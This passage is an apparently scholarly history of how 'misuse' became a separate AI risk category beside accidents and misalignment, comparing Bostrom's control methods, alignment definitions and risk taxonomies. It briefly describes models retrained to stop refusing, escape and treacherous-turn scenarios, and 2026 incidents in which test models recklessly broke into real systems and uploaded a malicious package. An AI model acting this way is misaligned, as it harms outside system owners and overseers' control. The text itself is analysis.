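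Allan Dafoe, one of the 2018 authors, also worked on the DeepMind paper. The paper shows how DeepMind justified the division in 2025, but we can only infer whether anyone reasoned this way in 2018.

### The people at the workshop

Specialists from other fields may have brought the category with them, which would explain why many of its terms come from those fields. The 2017 workshop included Ross Anderson, a Cambridge authority on computer security, and Paul Scharre and Heather Roff, who studied autonomous weapons. "Red teaming" and "dual use" came from older security fields, and Anthropic later modeled its safety levels on those used in biology.

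Work on AI misuse borrowed ideas as well as words from arms control. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* raised the possibility of monitoring the world's computing hardware, much as fissile materials and chemical plants are monitored. Biden's 2023 executive order moved toward this by requiring reports on large computing clusters.

But many people at the workshop knew the older vocabulary well, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain the new terms. Stuart Armstrong, Toby Ord and Eric Drexler came from Bostrom's institute, and Jan Leike and Victoria Krakovna worked on technical AI safety at DeepMind. Brundage and colleagues also thanked Bostrom, among others, for commenting on drafts or discussing related topics with them.

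Brundage was himself an insider who borrowed from other fields. In an April 2018 interview with Y Combinator (2018), a start-up investor, he said AI researchers might learn from the norms of biotechnology and computer security. His example was responsible disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the affected company before publishing it. He thought researchers should discuss doing the same when they found a way to fool the software in driverless cars.

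He also applied security ideas to the older subject. Countries had made nuclear agreements workable through inspections and satellite monitoring. He suggested that if they could inspect one another's AI systems in a similar way, a country might credibly promise that its general AI would not attack anyone. The participants' backgrounds therefore explain where the terms came from better than why the categories remained separate.

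Sociological research helps explain how the concern spread. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues describe the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied how it sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Its members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives them a continuing voice in public debate about AI.

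The seven cases fit this description. Amodei, Clark, Brundage, Dafoe and Avin had all taken part in the 2017 workshop, and each contributed to at least one later case. People in such a network could pass a worry about misuse from Oxford to a company and then to a Senate hearing. But people who know one another this well could just as easily have used the same vocabulary.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) suggest in *What Is AI Safety?* that a field's boundaries affect what researchers read, whom they work with, and whom officials treat as experts. A separate category for misuse may have allowed a malware analyst to contribute without first accepting Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence. This is plausible, but it is an inference from how academic fields work in general.

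### Misuse in existing systems

Superintelligence did not exist in 2017, so researchers could not experiment on it, but anyone could buy a drone or download face recognition software. Avin told the Future of Life Institute that the biggest change was that machine learning now worked, at least in some areas. Brundage told Y Combinator that he searched new papers for applications that would soon be efficient enough for wide use.

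The funder Open Philanthropy had noticed the difference too. In 2015 it described government surveillance with machine learning as a possibility "in the shorter term". Losing control of an AI, by contrast, seems to require a system that can reason about a very wide range of subjects and act as an agent. Narrower systems might change the world before anyone builds such a system.

Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, described a similar division in the interview with Avin. The institute had helped pay for the report on malicious use, but its 2018 grants were only for the safety of artificial general intelligence. She said that plenty of people were by then working on nearer-term problems such as security, privacy and fairness, but that long-term safety was still the most neglected area, so the institute would concentrate on it.

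Some later researchers make much the same distinction. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety from Bostrom through "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and describes AI security as a related field that adapts the same concerns to present-day systems.

Timing cannot fully explain the separate category, though, because "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had already illustrated accidents with an everyday example, an office cleaning robot. After 2016, researchers could also study accidents in existing systems. When biology became the leading misuse concern in 2023, Amodei's main warning was about models two or three years away.

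Brundage, one of the people most responsible for the misuse category, also came to reject the division between short-term and long-term concerns. On the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, he and his OpenAI colleagues Clark and Amanda Askell gave an interview to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice (*Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*). Brundage called the distinction "super overblown" and admitted that he had helped to spread it. He argued that the same companies and governments would have to deal with both kinds of concern, possibly through the same steps. Misuse was easier to work on because existing systems were available, but he did not think it belonged to the short term.

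### Tests with a baseline

Perhaps misuse became a separate category because researchers could measure it. They could test for uplift, but they had no comparable test for loss of control.

Another advantage in testing safeguards against misuse, according to Shah and colleagues, is that a laboratory's staff can play the attacker. If they cannot get dangerous help from a model, an outsider may not be able to either. Real attackers might try much harder, so the testers need something to compensate, such as full knowledge of the defences. If the model lacks the dangerous ability even without safeguards, the laboratory can argue that safeguards are unnecessary.

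The 2023 frameworks support this explanation, since they were far more detailed about misuse than about alignment.

Measurement came too late to have created the category. The 2018 report contains little measurement, and both Amodei's Senate warning and Anthropic's first threshold based on uplift came before anyone had published a controlled comparison in biology. The tests shaped the companies' rules after misuse had already become a priority.

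A harm could also be dropped from a framework even if it was measurable. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, although researchers had been measuring the credibility of generated news since GPT-2.

### Talking to governments

Governments already had laws and agencies for weapons, fraud and hacking, but none for a machine with goals of its own. If writing for governments shaped the misuse category, descriptions of misuse should have become more official in tone as the people writing them spent more time with officials.

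There is good evidence that some of the group thought about their choice of words. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* called for a better public story about AI than the "robot apocalypse" or the "automation boon", and suggested "dual-use" as a possible replacement. This is the closest the group came to explaining a choice of words, and the reason given was how people would understand AI research.

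Clark described himself to 80,000 Hours as a translator who spent perhaps half his time talking to policymakers and others about AI. He had found that policymakers think about the next four or five years but rarely hear a coherent technical account of what might happen in that time. Tim Hwang, who had worked on public policy at Google, told Y Combinator that people would agree AI was a big deal, get into a room, and then wonder what they were supposed to do. Harmful deepfakes were a specific problem that policymakers could legislate against, and a Republican senator had already introduced a bill to do so.

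Biden's executive order is the strongest evidence for this explanation, but its "dual-use" label also covered models that evade human control. Officials were evidently able to accept the older worry about losing control of AI when it was put in security language, so they did not need it separated from misuse.

The 2018 group also expected that the default controls on AI might resemble the old export controls on cryptography, and said this "may well be a path we should avoid". Avin compared AI with electricity, which people can also use to do harm, although nobody vets every electricity customer. He did not expect heavy-handed regulation to be the answer.

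The order of events also limits this explanation. Open Philanthropy used the distinction in 2015 to plan its own grants, not to persuade legislators. OpenAI's first rules for GPT-3 covered spam and fake grassroots campaigns, which had little to do with weapons agencies. The audience probably explains the emphasis on biology and hacking in 2023 better than it explains the category itself.

### Rules for customers

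A company can respond to a customer who sends spam by closing the account, but accidents require other remedies. Once OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, it needed a list of forbidden uses that its staff could enforce. The recommendations it published with Cohere and AI21 Labs in 2022 put misuse and unintentional harm under separate headings.

The definition of misuse also changed in a way that suits developers. Brundage and colleagues had judged harm from the victim's point of view, while Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user causing harm against the developer's intent. A developer can write its intentions into a contract and check whether customers keep to them, but this definition excludes the developer's own harmful decisions.

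The older definition would have been hard to enforce. When the Future of Life Institute asked Avin about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had used data from millions of Facebook users for political campaigns, he could not say whether this counted as malicious use. The people involved may have meant to cause harm, or they may have disregarded the harm while seeking an advantage in an ordinary political contest. OpenAI avoided the question in 2021 by banning political campaigning outright.

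The need to manage customers explains the period after 2020 well, but it cannot have produced the category, which existed before there were customers. OpenAI had no paying users of GPT-2. Rules against misuse were also not limited to businesses, since BigScience put similar ones in the licence for a model it gave away.

### A reason to keep models closed

A less flattering explanation is that the risk of misuse gives companies a respectable reason not to share their models. If this is right, companies would warn about misuse when secrecy is profitable, and people with nothing to sell would worry about it less.

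OpenAI listed revenue among its reasons for selling access to GPT-3, which shows that it had a commercial interest but not how much that interest mattered.

In the GPT-2 interview with 80,000 Hours, Clark compared OpenAI to a lawn mower company that tells the press it has made "a slightly leaky mower", which most manufacturers would not do. He said OpenAI publicized GPT-2's possible harms because it knew journalists thought the harmful side of AI got too little coverage, and it hoped a better discussion would follow. Brundage added that other researchers had withheld work before, but that OpenAI was new in giving misuse as its explicit reason and trying to make this a norm for other laboratories.

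OpenAI therefore sought attention for the risk of misuse, and said so. It may also have wanted to look important, as critics suspected, but neither man described a plan to protect future sales.

The 2018 report is the hardest case to explain by commercial interest. Most of its authors worked for universities and nonprofits, and they had warned against using misuse as an excuse to keep models closed. A company looking for such an excuse could also have cited the control problem, since it would be dangerous to release a model that might escape its makers' control. Commercial interest may explain why companies welcomed the argument from misuse, but it gives them no reason to prefer a separate category.

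### Was there a decision?

The 2018 group defined AI safety as covering only unintended harm, which left out misuse such as a criminal using a program to write phishing messages. There seems to be no record that anyone considered and rejected extending the vocabulary of the control problem to misuse.

Brundage was willing to extend the older terms to problems other than misuse. Two months after the report came out, he told Y Combinator that many current issues, such as bias and fairness, could be framed as "value alignment problems". He reasoned that a biased system and a disobedient superintelligence both fail to behave as people want, even if the second has far more ways to act. He did not say the same of phishing or drone attacks. He may have thought the argument did not apply when a user wanted the harm, but that is a guess.

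Avin and Krakovna also saw connections between misuse and accidents. Avin thought that interpretable systems might be easier to secure, and that restricting the spread of a capability might give developers less reason to skimp on safety to beat a rival. Krakovna saw rapid progress as a common cause, because it kept producing surprising failures that could happen by accident or be exploited. Neither proposed merging the two subjects, and Avin said that both fields needed to grow.

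Later publications kept this boundary. Helen Toner, another of the report's 26 authors, later co-wrote an overview of AI safety for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Its definition of AI safety, as quoted by Harding and Kirk-Giannini, covers the causes of "unintended behavior in machine learning systems" and ways to make such systems reliable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) still lists misuse and misalignment separately because the categories help with explanation, though it notes that most risks combine several factors.

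On 11 February 2019, three days before OpenAI announced GPT-2, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed adding a third category, structure, to misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, they wrote that analysts had described misuse and accidents well, but they thought the two categories missed harms such as the weakening of nuclear deterrence.

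## Whether the control problem's terms could have covered misuse

Bostrom intended capability control and motivation selection for a superintelligence with faulty goals, but several safeguards that companies later built against malicious users resemble these methods.

| Bostrom's method | Closest safeguard against misuse | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Structured access | Boxing keeps a system from affecting the world, while structured access keeps people from copying or altering a system |
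| Incentive methods | Usage policies, account closures, lawsuits | These give a person, not the system, a reason to behave |
| Stunting | Removing dangerous papers from training data | A user can put the missing knowledge back |
| Tripwires | Monitoring, capability thresholds | When monitoring catches a customer, the customer loses access and the system keeps running |
| Motivation selection | Refusal training | The system disobeys the person using it |

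Bostrom suggested that a boxed system might communicate only through a slow text channel, or answer only yes or no. OpenAI likewise capped the length of GPT-3's output and the speed at which customers could request it. But Bostrom wanted to give a scheming machine less chance to manipulate its gatekeeper, whereas OpenAI was worried about people using the model to produce spam and propaganda.

The MIT group's proposal to remove the most dangerous biology papers from training data is a mild form of stunting. Bostrom doubted that withholding information would hold back a superintelligence, which might infer the missing facts from scraps of related knowledge. With present models, a more obvious weakness is that users can supply the missing information. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested such filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) and found that it withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training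 on texts about biological threats, but that the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

Of the control problem's terms, "tripwires" fits misuse best. Bostrom wanted programmers to test a system's abilities often and to slow or pause it if it came near a dangerous level, which nearly describes Anthropic's 2023 policy. His warning about impatient managers who switch the system back on applies equally to companies that revise their own thresholds. Monitoring customers is a looser match, because when OpenAI caught a spammer, it could close the account without pausing GPT-3 for everyone else.

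Incentives are better suited to preventing misuse than to solving the problem Bostrom had in mind. He gave the example of a charitable foundation that obeys the law because it might otherwise face fines or closure. He doubted that such sanctions would restrain a superintelligence with no serious rivals, but they do restrain most people and companies.

Refusal training is a form of motivation selection, since it changes what a model tries to do. Whether it counts as control depends on who is supposed to be in control. Bostrom mostly wrote about a project that builds a system and then runs it itself, whereas a company that sells access builds a system for its customers to use. A chatbot that refuses to help a customer make a poison is still doing what the company trained it to do.

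Refusals are also easier to remove than Bostrom's argument would suggest. He expected a superintelligence to protect its goals from change, because an agent that keeps its present goals is more likely to achieve them. The models of 2023 did not resist retraining, so someone who stole one could train it to stop refusing. A model that did resist would also be harder for its own developer to correct.

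Both kinds of safeguard are limited because other developers may not use them. Katja Grace noted in *Superintelligence 13* that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to delay a superintelligence, since someone less careful may build another without them. Similarly, a criminal whom one company turns away can try another company's model.

Other safeguards have no counterpart among Bostrom's methods. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, repairing software and filtering spam make an attack less likely to succeed without changing the AI system. Staged release contradicts his reasoning. He expected a gradual release to reveal little about a superintelligence because of the treacherous turn. But most spammers have no reason to wait, so a company can learn from early abuse and tighten its rules.

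### The sponsor and the developers

Bostrom's first principal–agent problem is between a project's sponsor and its developers. Both are people, so misuse might seem to belong there. Bostrom's example of a disloyal technician who redirects the machine to serve himself fits this problem exactly.

Economists also apply the idea outside employment. An insurer, for example, cannot watch how carefully its customers drive once it has insured them. OpenAI was in a similar position with customers who had accepted its usage policy, so the first problem could also include a customer who breaks that policy.

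Principal-agent theory could not cover a thief, who has not agreed to act for the principal. It also leaves out the victims, because it judges success by the principal's interests. Suppose a dictator pays loyal engineers to build a surveillance system, and it works as they designed it. The dictator has solved both of Bostrom's agency problems, even though the system is used to imprison dissidents. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) would class this as malicious use.

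Bostrom defined the control problem before he warned that an obedient oracle could be misused, and he did not add a third agency problem for the public.

### Aligned with whom?

In April 2018, two months after the report on malicious use, Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, published *Clarifying "AI alignment"*. He defined an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He knew this definition was narrower than some others. He wanted to separate getting an AI to try to do the right thing from working out what the right thing is.

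This definition leaves misuse out, since a program that writes phishing emails for a criminal is aligned with the criminal. Its narrowness is useful because researchers can study how to make a system follow its operator without first agreeing on which operators deserve help.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, asked whose wishes an AI should serve. He compared aligning a system with a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. A system that simply satisfies its user's preferences may harm others, because some users want to harm people. People also disagree deeply about morality, so Gabriel looked for principles they could still accept as fair. For instance, they might choose the principles without knowing what their own position in society would be.

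Gabriel and many colleagues developed this further in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which treats alignment as a relationship among an AI assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant that unduly favours its user at society's expense counts as misaligned, so the phishing program is misaligned even if it serves the criminal faithfully.

This is the most successful extension of the older vocabulary, and it works because Gabriel and his colleagues counted the public as a party. But it means engineers can no longer tell whether a system is aligned by asking its user. It also does not help against a criminal who builds his own system and does not want to align it with society.

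### Starting from the danger

At least one researcher had put deliberate harm at the centre of AI safety before the 2017 workshop. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) listed four causes that might make an AI system dangerous: someone's deliberate act, a mistake, the system's environment, and changes the system makes to itself. Each could operate before or after the system's release.

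The deliberate cases before release include military robots and sabotage by a programmer, a tester or even a janitor. After release, a hacker might reverse a single sign in the code of a system meant to cure cancer, so that it tries to maximise cancer cases. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, also expected off-the-shelf AI with a "just add goals" design, making it easy to order a system to do harm. The report on malicious use, which he later wrote with 25 others, contains a nearly identical phrase.

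Yampolskiy borrowed terms from Bostrom, such as "treacherous turn" and "domesticity", but argued that deliberately malevolent design was the most important problem in AI safety. One reason was that a malicious designer can deliberately build in every other kind of fault. Another was that sceptics can dismiss an accident as something that may never happen, but they cannot say this of a system designed to be dangerous. His paper is good evidence that a researcher could treat misuse as part of AI safety while using the control problem's vocabulary.

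Yampolskiy's scheme fits a weapon or a sabotaged machine better than an ordinary tool that someone misuses, because a system like GPT-3 stays the same when a spammer uses it. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which took his scheme as its starting point, could still classify generating fake news with a language model as a deliberate cause acting after release.

Sorting by intention is also difficult because people disagree about what counts as harm. Yampolskiy discussed an AI that the Islamic State builds correctly to enforce its religious law, and one that Western countries build correctly to enforce liberal democracy. Each side might consider the other's system malevolent. He classified both as mistakes in design, which is odd because both systems do what their makers want.

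Bostrom returned to deliberate harm in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which covers dangerous technologies in general. He compared inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn, and asked what would happen if one of them made it easy to devastate civilisation. Such an invention might be a weapon anyone could make at home, a weapon that rewards whichever state strikes first, or something that looks harmless but isn't. These cases correspond roughly to misuse, structural risk and accident.

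He considered four remedies: holding back dangerous technologies, changing people's motives, policing people so closely that nobody can carry out an attack, and governing the world more effectively. Changing people's motives is motivation selection applied to human beings, and preventive policing is a kind of capability control. In his most extreme illustration, everybody wears a device that sends video and sound for AI to analyse. He acknowledged that surveillance on this scale could entrench a despotic government.

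The comparison shows a limit of the older vocabulary. Engineers can confine a machine, read its internal states and rewrite its goals without wronging anyone, at least if the machine has no interests, but doing the same to a population of possible attackers would be tyranny. A theory of misuse therefore needs ideas about rights, privacy and punishment that Bostrom had little need for in his chapter on control.

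### Between accident and misuse

In February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe described the division of AI risks into misuse and accidents as "a prevailing approach in the field". They objected that it draws attention to the last step in a chain of causes, so people try to change a malicious person's motives or access to the technology, or to make an engineer more careful. Sometimes replacing one person would barely change the risk. It may then be more useful to ask what conditions created the risk, as one might ask why a slope was steep enough for an avalanche rather than who set it off.

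Their main example was the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cuts to their unit. Better engineers might have helped, and so would weaker incentives to take the risk.

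Zwetsloot and Dafoe also described harm that involves neither misuse nor malfunction. Some historians think railways helped cause the First World War, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise everything at once. AI might create similar pressure if it helped a country track its rival's nuclear missiles and submarines, since the rival might then fear losing them and escalate first.

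Krueger (2023), a machine learning researcher, complained in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that neither term describes negligence. "Accident" suggests a harm that nobody could have predicted, and "misuse" suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world. Krueger expected a case in between, in which people accept some risk of catastrophe because they stand to gain a great deal. He asked others to stop presenting the two terms as a dichotomy.

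Much of the resulting argument was about the word "accident". John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, associated it with an obvious risk that nobody had dealt with, as in many industrial accidents. Rohin Shah, who was later first author on DeepMind's AGI safety paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it implies that no particular person or company was at fault. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but he thought that blaming developers leads people to believe that being more careful is enough, when competition keeps pushing developers to be less careful.

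Steven Byrnes, another researcher, defended the distinction between an AI that does what its designers specifically intended and one that does something they never wanted. He said newcomers often assume that a warning about extinction must be about someone using AI to kill everyone, even after he repeatedly explains that he means something else. But he agreed that accident and misuse do not cover every catastrophe. For example, he would use neither term if two countries each told an AI to win a war and everyone died in the fighting.

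One way out is to stop treating structure as a third box. Whittlestone and a co-author, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, described it as a perspective that people can apply to any risk, including accidents and misuse. A reader's comment on their post added a set of grades from law that fills the gap Krueger had found:

| Grade | What the person knew |
|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm |
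| Oblique intent | Knew that the harm would follow as a side effect |
| Recklessness | Knew that it might follow |
| Negligence | Should have known that it might follow |
| Accident | Could not have been expected to know |

These grades work well for developers and users but are harder to apply to an AI system, because people may disagree about what it knew, or whether it knew anything.

### Stolen models and tests that went wrong

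Theft can be hard to place in a single category. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's language model LLaMA on the forum 4chan, although Meta had shared it only with approved researchers. The leak was deliberate, but the person who posted the model may not have wanted to hurt anyone. If a terrorist stole a stronger model, retrained it to stop refusing and used it to plan an attack, that would plainly be misuse, and the developer might have been negligent too. Bostrom's terms fit this case poorly, because his test of success was whether a system serves the person who runs it, and the retrained model does.

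The thief might also try to seize power with the model and lose control of it. Rob Bensinger, who replied to Krueger, would treat a would-be dictator who fails at alignment as an accident risk, since the dictator's wishes no longer affect the outcome. That makes sense for predicting what the model will do, but it is less helpful for prevention, because better security would have stopped the thief. Yampolskiy imagined another case, in which outsiders free an unsafe AI from a laboratory because they believe all intelligent beings should be free.

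Some of the break-ins of 2026 involved no malicious person. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

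The 2018 definition of malicious use would exclude these break-ins, because the testers did not intend to compromise anyone's security. The configuration error makes them look like accidents. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

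Under Christiano's definition, the answer depends on what the models were trying to do. A model that mistook a real company for part of the simulation was still trying to do what the testers wanted, while one that suspected the company was real and carried on was not. The owner of the affected system suffers the same intrusion in both cases, as they would from a criminal, so the distinction matters mainly for deciding what to fix.

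### Current taxonomies

Later schemes have more categories, but most still keep one for people who intend harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the risks into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. In 2025, OpenAI's statement on safety, quoted by Mowshowitz, named three kinds of failure, and Google DeepMind's paper named four areas of risk. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, kept three broad groups in its February 2026 edition.

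| Scheme | People who intend harm | AI that escapes control or has the wrong aims | Carelessness or faults | Competition and social change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Malicious use | Rogue AIs | Organisational risks | AI races |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Human misuse | Misaligned AI | Partly under misaligned AI | Societal disruption |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Misuse | Misalignment | Mistakes | Structural risks |
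| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Malicious use | Malfunctions | Malfunctions | Systemic risks |

The category "misuse" has changed little since 2016, but some schemes have split its old counterpart, "accident". Hendrycks and colleagues and Google DeepMind separate an AI with its own aims from ordinary carelessness, while the other two schemes do not fully do so. *The AI Risk Spectrum* goes further by listing accidents with race dynamics and indifference, apart from its main groups of misuse, misalignment and systemic risks.

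The groups overlap in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a case that combines a race, a careless organisation and a malicious user. Under pressure from competitors, a company spends less on security, so one of its systems leaks to someone who uses it to do harm.

OpenAI defined misuse as applying AI in ways that violate "laws and democratic values". Mowshowitz objected that legality is not the worry when somebody assembles a new virus, and that existing laws were not written for a world with very capable AI. He also expected much of the harm to come from ordinary use, which need not involve misuse or misalignment, as people hand one decision after another to AI because doing so is locally efficient.

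*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 paper that reviews earlier taxonomies, concludes that their coverage and categories seem "fairly subjective". One alternative is to record several facts about each risk instead of choosing a single label. The finished AI risk repository records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was intended, and whether it arose before or after release. A stolen model that escapes its thief can then be described without classifying it as either misuse or an accident.

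### What "AI safety" should include

People also still disagree about the boundary of the whole field. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger recalls that people who were worried about human extinction adopted the phrase "AI safety" around 2015. He believes they wanted to make their concern more respectable by including problems such as self-driving car crashes. Some later began to say "existential safety", because the broader phrase had diluted their original meaning.

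In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) compare the current use of "safety" with its use in engineering, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They argue that in AI the word has spread to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder ones, such as effects on mental wellbeing. They do not say whether this is progress. A broader word can draw attention to neglected harms, but it can also make serious ones seem less distinct.

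Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count a research project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which brings in misuse along with bias and loss of privacy. They point out that a language model's hate speech and bomb instructions both come from the text it learned from. They also argue that a field will prevent more harm if it judges each project on its merits than if it rules some out in advance. They want laboratories to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

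Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first wherever it promised to prevent more harm. Funders would then have to compare projects as different as preventing a pandemic and reducing bias in hiring, which is difficult when the probability of the pandemic is disputed.

The narrower conceptions they reject would limit the field to future catastrophes or to engineering methods. They pay less attention to the restriction to unintended harm, which once kept misuse out. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" includes that restriction in its definition, yet they cite the definition as support for their own broad one. Their reasoning also counts against the restriction, since a poisoning does the same damage whether or not anybody intended it. But people who accept their definition can still give misuse its own name. Retraining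 a model and screening DNA orders may both prevent that poisoning, but they require different experts.
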